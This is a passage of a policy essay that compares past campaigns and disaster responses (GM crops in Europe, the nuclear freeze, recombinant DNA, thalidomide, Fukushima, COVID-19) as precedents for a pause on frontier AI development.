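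Support was as high in 1983 as in 1982 and did not collapse before the movement did. Yet people's sense that a nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982, Powell finds in a master's thesis on the period's nuclear fears. Nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, but it does not seem to have made war feel any closer. News coverage of the campaign fell quickly after 1983. Polls on AI similarly suggest wide support but low salience.

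Some of the support may also have been shallow. In a March 1982 *Newsweek* poll that Maar cites, 60% favoured a freeze but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. After the November ballots, a poll for *Time* found that 32% of Americans thought the campaign was a genuine grass-roots movement, and 54% thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before.

The two governments never negotiated the freeze that the campaign demanded, but Wittner argues that the campaign pushed Reagan towards arms control. Members of his administration had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, but in April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. From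 1985 he had a willing partner in the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who met Western peace campaigners and credited them with influencing his thinking.

White House records support part of this account. That same April, Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". But one aide argued that the administration should adopt the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement. Reagan's new language is therefore good evidence that the campaign worried him, but weaker evidence that it changed what he wanted.

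Historians disagree about how much Reagan's views needed to change. Several recent biographers, whom Maar criticises, portray him as having always hated nuclear weapons. Peterson (2011) warns in *Peace through strength* that both sides are biased, because Reagan's historians tend to ignore the antinuclear movement and former members wrote much of the movement's history.

The movement may have had more effect on Congress. In December 1982 both chambers held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme before. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* reports that the share of Americans who wanted higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, and attributes the drop to the movement. But Reagan increased military spending enormously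 in those years, and Wlezien's thermostat theory predicts that demand for more would have fallen even without the movement.

The campaign probably changed how Reagan talked, made some weapons harder to fund, and gave him a political reason to negotiate. It is much less clear that it caused the treaties of the late 1980s, because those also needed Gorbachev, who took power after the movement had peaked. This is a mixed precedent for AI campaigners. Popular pressure may get leaders to negotiate without getting them to accept a pause, and the benefits may come only after the campaign has faded.

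The freeze campaign also had an advantage that a campaign for an AI pause lacks, because people already knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. The United States had destroyed two cities in 1945, so the campaign was trying to prevent a second, much larger disaster.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium on the research, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts. Scientists accepted it voluntarily, so it didn't need a law or public support.

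The pause lasted only months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do about it. Grace, who wrote a detailed study of the meeting, describes its main task as designing safety guidelines. Those guidelines allowed the research to resume. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned many of them into rules for the laboratories it funded.

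Public controversy came mostly after the scientists had acted. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban all such research, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The city then asked seven residents to study the question. They included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience in biological research.

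The seven members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, according to Cambridge Day. In December they unanimously recommended that the research continue under guidelines adapted from the NIH's, and the council made the recommendation law in 1977. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey made a similar choice about AI. Seven people in a university city are not a representative sample, but they had thought about the subject for longer than poll respondents usually do.

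The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years, most quickly in the early 1980s, as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Other industrial countries loosened theirs at about the same time. By one estimate, the episode delayed the research by at most two or three years.

The lack of accidents was one reason for the change. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* says that scientists' support for strict controls also weakened as they realised how much money the technology could make. Private companies, which the NIH rules did not cover, were doing more of the work. Some scientists regretted having spoken out. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes the geneticist James Watson calling the moratorium a "silly emotional response".

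The scientists of 1974 could not know how the experiments would turn out, so relaxing the rules does not prove that the pause was a mistake. A long pause would have taught them little, and Amodei made a similar objection to pausing AI in 2023. The biologists instead paused briefly and then allowed experiments to resume under precautions. This worked because they could do the experiments in sealed rooms and stop if something went wrong. People who fear superintelligence doubt that there would be a second attempt if something went wrong with AI.

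European governments kept their restrictions on GM food for many years, although it had not caused the feared harm. The main difference from the recombinant DNA pause seems to be who decided when to lift the restrictions. The scientists who had called for the pause wanted to resume their research, and they helped decide when they could. European governments answered to voters who saw no reason to lift the restrictions quickly.

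### Conditions for success without a disaster

The three campaigns faced different obstacles. The table compares them with a campaign to pause frontier AI.

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear freeze | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organised opponents | Seed companies | The president and his administration | Few in 1974, more once companies saw profits | The president, investors and many AI companies |
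| Available substitute | Ordinary crops | Weapons that both sides already had | Other biological research | Existing AI models |
| Who had to agree | A few national governments | Two superpowers | A small group of scientists and their funders | Companies and governments in at least the United States and China |
| Economic stakes | Small for shoppers | Large military budgets | Small at first | Very large |
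| Restriction won | No new approvals for almost five years | None, but possibly some influence on arms control | A pause of some months, then safety rules | No pause so far |

Powerful opponents did not always win. Monsanto and its competitors were large companies, but supermarkets had more customers to lose and sided with the campaigners. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. One could argue in 2023 that the AI industry lobbied less than the biotechnology industry had, but that argument is now out of date because of the money behind Leading the Future alone.

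Some AI company leaders support a slowdown, though not a pause, so AI campaigners have allies inside the industry, which opponents of GM crops never had at Monsanto. But AI has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets, meaning a few large buyers that could refuse a new model without losing much.

People lose little from a restriction when they have a good substitute. Ordinary soybeans were just as good for shoppers, since the GM varieties mostly saved farmers money. The same public was far more welcoming when the benefits were clearer. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that Europeans who opposed GM food were very positive about using genetic technology to make medicines. An AI pause resembles both cases, because people could keep their existing models but would have to wait for any cures or income that better ones might bring.

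Only a few companies can build frontier models, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch than if they were policing thousands of farms. But a country that paused AI alone would still be exposed to a superintelligence built abroad, whereas Europe could keep GM crops out of its own fields without anyone else's consent. In this respect AI is closer to the nuclear freeze, which depended on Moscow as well as Washington. Of the campaigns discussed here, the freeze had the most public support, but its campaigners failed to get what they asked for.

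AI also has by far the highest economic stakes. Companies sold about $2.3 billion worth of GM seeds worldwide in 1999, while the technology companies that pay for frontier AI were already worth trillions of dollars in 2023. The biologists stopped before much money depended on their work, and became less keen on strict rules once it did. This supports Dickens's argument that AI becomes harder to pause as it becomes more valuable.

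The legal starting point may matter as much as any of these factors. AI campaigners in the United States, like the American opponents of GM food, need a new law, because companies are currently allowed to train more powerful models. If Congress passed only the part of the Sanders–Casar bill that requires federal approval for advanced systems, later campaigners would just need to persuade a regulator to withhold approval, which is closer to what European campaigners did.

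Studying only campaigns known for having achieved something can also mislead us about what helps campaigns win. Suppose that 100 campaigns seek limits on a technology before any disaster and ten win. If eight of the ten winners had a cheap substitute available, someone who studied only the winners would conclude that substitutes are important. But if 72 of the 90 losers had one too, campaigns with a substitute won 10% of the time (8 out of 80), the same rate as campaigns without one (2 out of 20).

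Comparing successes with failures helps to avoid this mistake. In June 1998, Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering, although they had followed many of the same arguments as their neighbours. The American campaign against GM food, which also failed, is a more useful comparison because it involved the same crops, the same companies and some of the same campaigners as the European one. But the American public was less worried, the country had no BSE crisis of its own, and its approval system did not let a few reluctant governments block a crop. We cannot tell from one pair of cases which of these differences was decisive. The American case is still relevant to AI, because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

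## What governments did during and after disasters

Governments that have resisted a restriction for years sometimes adopt it within weeks of a disaster. But the new rules may not address what went wrong, and support for them may fade along with the news coverage.

### Thalidomide and the US drug law of 1962

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

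In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry. The FDA's historian John Swann explains that Kefauver thought patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. He was not looking for dangerous drugs, but the hearings also exposed careless research and companies that answered to almost nobody, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962*. Kefauver introduced a bill, but by the summer of 1962 it was in trouble, and his colleagues had removed his plan to make companies share their patents with competitors.

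Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States. According to Global Health NOW, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, until the evidence from abroad led the company to withdraw its application.

Doctors had linked thalidomide to birth defects by late 1961, but this did not immediately help Kefauver's bill. In July 1962 he told the press about the drug to revive the bill, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Americans then learned that the company had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets for trials on about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having babies with deformities. Congress passed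 a strengthened bill, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story broke.

The law's best-known rule made companies prove that a new drug worked. That rule would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. Kelsey had blocked it on safety grounds under the old law. Other parts of the new law addressed the disaster more directly. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and they could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had missed a deadline.

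The rule on effectiveness was still useful. According to the FDA, experts later reviewed the drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962 and found that about 40% were not effective. The thalidomide scandal helped solve this largely unrelated problem because Kefauver already had a bill that addressed it. He had also prepared patent proposals to make drugs cheaper, but they did not become law. The scandal had made legislators want to protect patients, which cheaper drugs would not have done.

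The same thing had happened a generation earlier. A bill to regulate drugs had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress passed a drug law in 1938. AIHP's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* notes that tragedies have often led to new drug laws. Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts this pattern, but historians of drug regulation naturally write about the bills that passed, so their accounts may overstate how often tragedies lead to laws.

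The case suggests that a serious AI incident could help to pass an AI bill written for another reason. If a bill about jobs or data centres were the only one ready after an AI-assisted cyberattack, it might become the main response. Its supporters would probably have to add security rules, as legislators in 1962 added stronger safety rules. People who want a crisis to produce a pause therefore need a pause bill that legislators can plausibly present as a remedy for many kinds of incident.

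### Fukushima and nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany, more than 5,000 miles away, responded more strongly than almost any other country. Its conservative government had extended the lives of its reactors only six months earlier. Within three days of the accident, the government announced that it would temporarily shut the eight oldest. On 30 May it announced a bill to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022, and on 30 June the lower house of parliament passed it with 513 of 600 votes.

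*Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) used a German panel survey to measure the public's reaction. The survey interviewed 10,089 people in both 2010 and 2011, and about half of the 2011 interviews took place after the accident. The study compared how much answers had changed since 2010 among people interviewed before the accident and among those interviewed after it. Before the accident, 28% were very concerned about environmental protection. The accident raised this share by 6 to 7 points, and after the government announced its bill, the share fell by 8 to 9 points. By 2012 it was no higher than it would have been without the accident.

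A question about the environment is only a rough measure of opposition to nuclear power, but Goebel and colleagues cite polls that measured it more directly. Support for closing all of Germany's nuclear plants rose from 62% in August 2010 to 71% three days after the Fukushima accident. Most Germans therefore already wanted the plants closed before the accident, which added only nine points.

The researchers think the phase-out bill helped calm people. If so, the effect resembles Wlezien's thermostat. But people may instead have lost interest as news coverage declined. Concern began to fall about six weeks after the accident, before the government announced the bill.

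To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers looked at the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union. German newspaper coverage rose and fell at almost the same rate after both accidents, but in 1986 the government did not phase out nuclear power. Concern rose by 10 to 12 points and was still 4 to 10 points above its earlier level in each of the next three years. This supports the researchers' view, although fallout from Chernobyl also reached German farms and gardens, which gave people another reason to stay worried. The Swiss government also decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power, yet Swiss concern about the environment did not fall back that year. Perhaps people were less reassured because no Swiss reactor closed immediately.

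*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys in Britain and Japan from before and after the Fukushima accident, and found little visible effect on opinion in Britain.

| Country and answer | Before the accident | After the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany: close all nuclear plants | 62% (August 2010) | 71% (March 2011) |
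| Britain: very or fairly concerned about nuclear power | 54% (early 2010) | 47% (August 2011) |
| Britain: keep the number of nuclear plants the same in the long run, or increase it | 46% (early 2010) | 44% (August 2011) |
| Japan: accept new nuclear plants if they help to tackle climate change | Just over 30% (January 2007) | Just over 20% (July 2011) |
| Japan: current rules are sufficient to control nuclear power | 19% (January 2007) | 9% (July 2011) |

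The British survey of August 2011 was online, while the earlier ones were face to face, so the fall in concern may not be real. It also took place more than five months after the accident, so it could have missed a brief rise in concern. Still, it shows no sign of a lasting turn against nuclear power. In the United States, Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in March 2012, the same share as in the week before the accident.

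Polls taken only after a disaster can exaggerate how much it changed public opinion. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compared surveys from different years with a poll that asked people, a few weeks after the accident, whether they had changed their minds. People overestimated how much their opinions had shifted. Asking people after an AI incident whether it has made them more worried would probably exaggerate the change too.

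### Why Germany closed its reactors and Britain did not

The difference in opinion partly explains the difference in policy, but a nine-point rise seems too small to explain why a government abandoned a policy it had adopted six months earlier. German opponents of nuclear power had also been preparing for decades. Their movement began in the 1970s and helped create the Green Party, which entered parliament in the early 1980s and was in government from 1998 to 2005. That government negotiated a phase-out with the energy companies, according to DW, so officials in 2011 could return to a policy the country had already tried.

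The conservatives could also see that doing nothing might lose them elections. Sixteen days after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative state, to lead a state government for the first time. The defeated premier was a close ally of Chancellor Angela Merkel and a strong supporter of nuclear power.

openDemocracy called the phase-out a direct result of the anti-nuclear movement, and claimed that no other country had a comparable one. The historian Uekoetter (2012) argues that Fukushima did not end nuclear power in Germany, because the industry had been in decline for more than three decades. Both accounts treat the accident as having completed something that was already under way.

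Neither of Britain's two largest parties opposed new reactors, so angry voters had no obvious way to punish the government. In 2015 the government was still promoting the most ambitious programme of new reactors in Western Europe, according to Johnstone and Stirling (2015), in *Why Germany is dumping nuclear power*. In the United States, leaders of both parties supported nuclear power. American regulators ordered plants to add emergency equipment but also licensed new reactors less than a year after the accident.

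*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) covers 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. The researchers concluded that a disaster is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches wider public opinion and major politicians support it. Intense protest is more likely where campaigners can build on existing organisations and an existing debate. The researchers present these as hypotheses for others to test, since they developed them from the same 12 cases.

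Support for restricting AI is already widespread in the United States, as support for phasing out nuclear power was in Germany before 2011. But the American campaign for a pause is much younger than the German anti-nuclear movement was, and it has no party of its own, though it has some well-known allies in Congress. If the German case is a guide, the campaign should care at least as much about gaining more such allies as about raising public support by a few points.

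### How well the nuclear restrictions fitted and lasted

An official German safety review concluded that a repeat of the Fukushima accident was virtually impossible in Germany, where large tsunamis are not a realistic danger. A separate ethics commission, which considered the broader question of what kind of risk the country should accept, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade anyway. Critics reply that coal replaced some of the lost electricity for years, and that coal pollution also kills people. Regulators elsewhere required better flood protection and backup power, which more closely addressed what went wrong at Fukushima.

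Concern in Germany was back to normal within a year, but the country's last reactors still closed in April 2023, only a few months late despite an energy crisis. The law set a closing date for each reactor, so supporters did not have to win the argument again every year. Taxpayers paid the energy companies €2.4 billion in damages, partly because the government had extended the reactors' operating lives and then reversed that decision.

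In Japan, trust in nuclear regulation collapsed, and by May 2012 every reactor had stopped. In September the government announced a plan to end nuclear power before 2040, but within days it said it would be flexible. Japan has since let a number of reactors restart. The public reacted more strongly than in Germany, but the restriction was less durable, perhaps because the government never made its plan legally binding.

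Csereklyei (2016), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, found that Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction wore off in some regions after 10 to 30 years. Delaying AI development that long would be very valuable to someone who thinks researchers need time to make AI safe, even without a permanent ban.

### COVID-19 and the next pandemic

Governments acted on COVID-19 faster and on a larger scale than most people would have expected. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. Much of the world closed schools and businesses that month. The United States authorised its first vaccine in December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. That speed depended on years of earlier research on similar vaccines and related viruses.

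Governments have done much less to prevent the next pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, roughly 3% of the cost of the March 2020 relief law. Congress never fully funded the plan, although in 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. More than half of the states passed laws limiting the emergency powers of public health officials, as some people became more determined to prevent further public health restrictions than to prevent another pandemic.

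Rules on risky research changed slowly too. The main dispute is about experiments that could make a virus more dangerous or help it spread. The US government paused funding for some of these in October 2014, after several accidents and lapses in federal laboratories. The accidents were something like a warning shot, since they revealed a danger without causing an outbreak. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, two years before COVID-19 appeared, and replaced it with a system for reviewing experiments individually.

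The US government issued a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research in May 2024, more than four years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A year later, Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until officials had written new rules. Disagreement over whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals probably contributed to the delay. People who disagree about the cause of a disaster will also disagree about which activity to restrict, although a government can hand out money without knowing the cause.

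In a 2021 survey for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found that most Americans thought the government should have spent more beforehand to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. So did most Trump voters and most people who did not trust the government. When the researchers repeated part of the survey in 2023, support for spending more on preventing disasters had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still preferred prevention to relief. Public opposition is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lack of funding.

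### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on why governments neglect prevention comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They studied floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters in almost all of the 3,141 counties in the United States, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up two kinds of federal spending in the three years before an election. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness was money spent beforehand, for example on flood control. They then estimated how each was related to the vote for the president's party:

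Vote share = a × ln(1 + relief per person) + b × ln(1 + preparedness per person) + other factors

The other factors included disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, and anything that made a particular county or election year unusual. Because of the logarithm, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. The estimate for a was 0.454, so increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)), or one additional vote for about every $27,000. The estimate for b was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so voters did not seem to reward preparedness.

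The researchers also estimated that when the government spent 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles, disaster damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%.

1. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it was about $49.4 million.
2. Preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million.
3. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle ($49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million).

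Because preparedness continues to prevent damage in later cycles, Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it saves about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out. The margin of error in the damage estimate implies a range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar for a single cycle. These figures are also averages, so the next project might save less than the ones the government had already chosen. Even so, the government was spending about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

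Voters may have preferred relief mainly because they wanted to receive money. When the researchers separated payments to individuals from relief that helped whole communities, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. A restriction on AI resembles the spending that won no votes, because it would protect everyone a little without paying anyone. But it need not cost taxpayers much, and a politician who fights AI companies may get more attention than one who funds a flood barrier.

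Gilens and colleagues argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Participants also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster preparedness proposals that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all proposals from legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, that difference means little, but the approval rate suggests that people support prevention at the ballot box as well as in surveys.

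Both studies could be right. The researchers told survey participants what each governor had spent. In a real election, voters see relief workers on the news but seldom hear about floods that were prevented. Gilens and colleagues add that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so they may not bother to publicise prevention. Many voters may therefore support prevention but pay little attention to it, and a politician who helped to pass an AI pause could have the same difficulty.

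### How often disasters teach governments anything

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), a book about aviation security, terrorism, earthquakes and hurricanes, Birkland found that disasters regularly got officials to discuss a problem but led to learning much less reliably. By learning, he means using what an event revealed to change a policy so that it addresses the problem better, so a new law alone does not show that a government has learned. The results varied by type of disaster. Conditions that helped included news coverage, a public that cared, existing advocacy groups, and ideas that specialists had developed beforehand.

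Birkland's cases do not provide a general rate, such as one disaster in three, that we could apply to AI. It is also hard to tell whether people have learned from a disaster or only appear to have. Birkland later warned that official reports on the "lessons" of a disaster often serve to show that someone is doing something, and may be written before anyone has had time to work out what happened. After an AI incident, a better sign of learning than such a report would be a change in how companies test or contain their systems, along with evidence that the change would have stopped the incident.

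### Preparation and crisis response compared

Neither approach is better in every respect, as the campaigns that won restrictions without a disaster and the responses to actual disasters show.

| | Pressure before a disaster | Response to a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Usually years, and often no result | Three days for the first German shutdowns, sixteen for the COVID-19 relief law, and under three months for the US drug law |
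| Scope | Usually limited to what opponents will accept or cannot block | Can be enormous, but most of the effort may go into the current emergency |
| Fit | Specialists have time to design it, but may misjudge a danger that nobody has seen | Good if a suitable proposal exists; otherwise legislators use what they have |
| Durability | Good where opponents would need new approvals or votes to undo it | Good where a law sets dates or creates lasting duties; poor for promises and temporary funding |
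| Harm suffered first | None from the danger itself, though people may lose benefits | Thousands of disabled children in the case of thalidomide, and millions of deaths in the case of COVID-19 |

Of the responses that lasted, the German phase-out and the American drug law were the fastest, and in both cases someone had done much of the work years earlier. Kefauver's bill had stalled before the crisis, but without it the crisis might have led only to stricter safety tests, with no requirement to show that drugs worked. When a danger emerges gradually through small harms, it is therefore sensible to prepare early and expect success to take a long time.

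Even when that plan succeeds, it comes too late for the people already harmed, as the drug law did for the children thalidomide had injured. The United States and Germany were also lucky that most of the suffering that changed their laws happened in other countries. An AI incident abroad could likewise lead a country to restrict AI before its own people were harmed, but only if the damage didn't spread.

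Governments can respond to a disaster only if people survive it with enough power to act. After thalidomide, Fukushima and COVID-19, legislatures could still pass laws and officials could still enforce them. People who doubt that there will be a survivable warning shot fear that the first serious AI disaster could kill everyone or leave people unable to control AI. Bills drafted in advance to be passed after a disaster would then be useless, so a restriction could work only if it was already in force.
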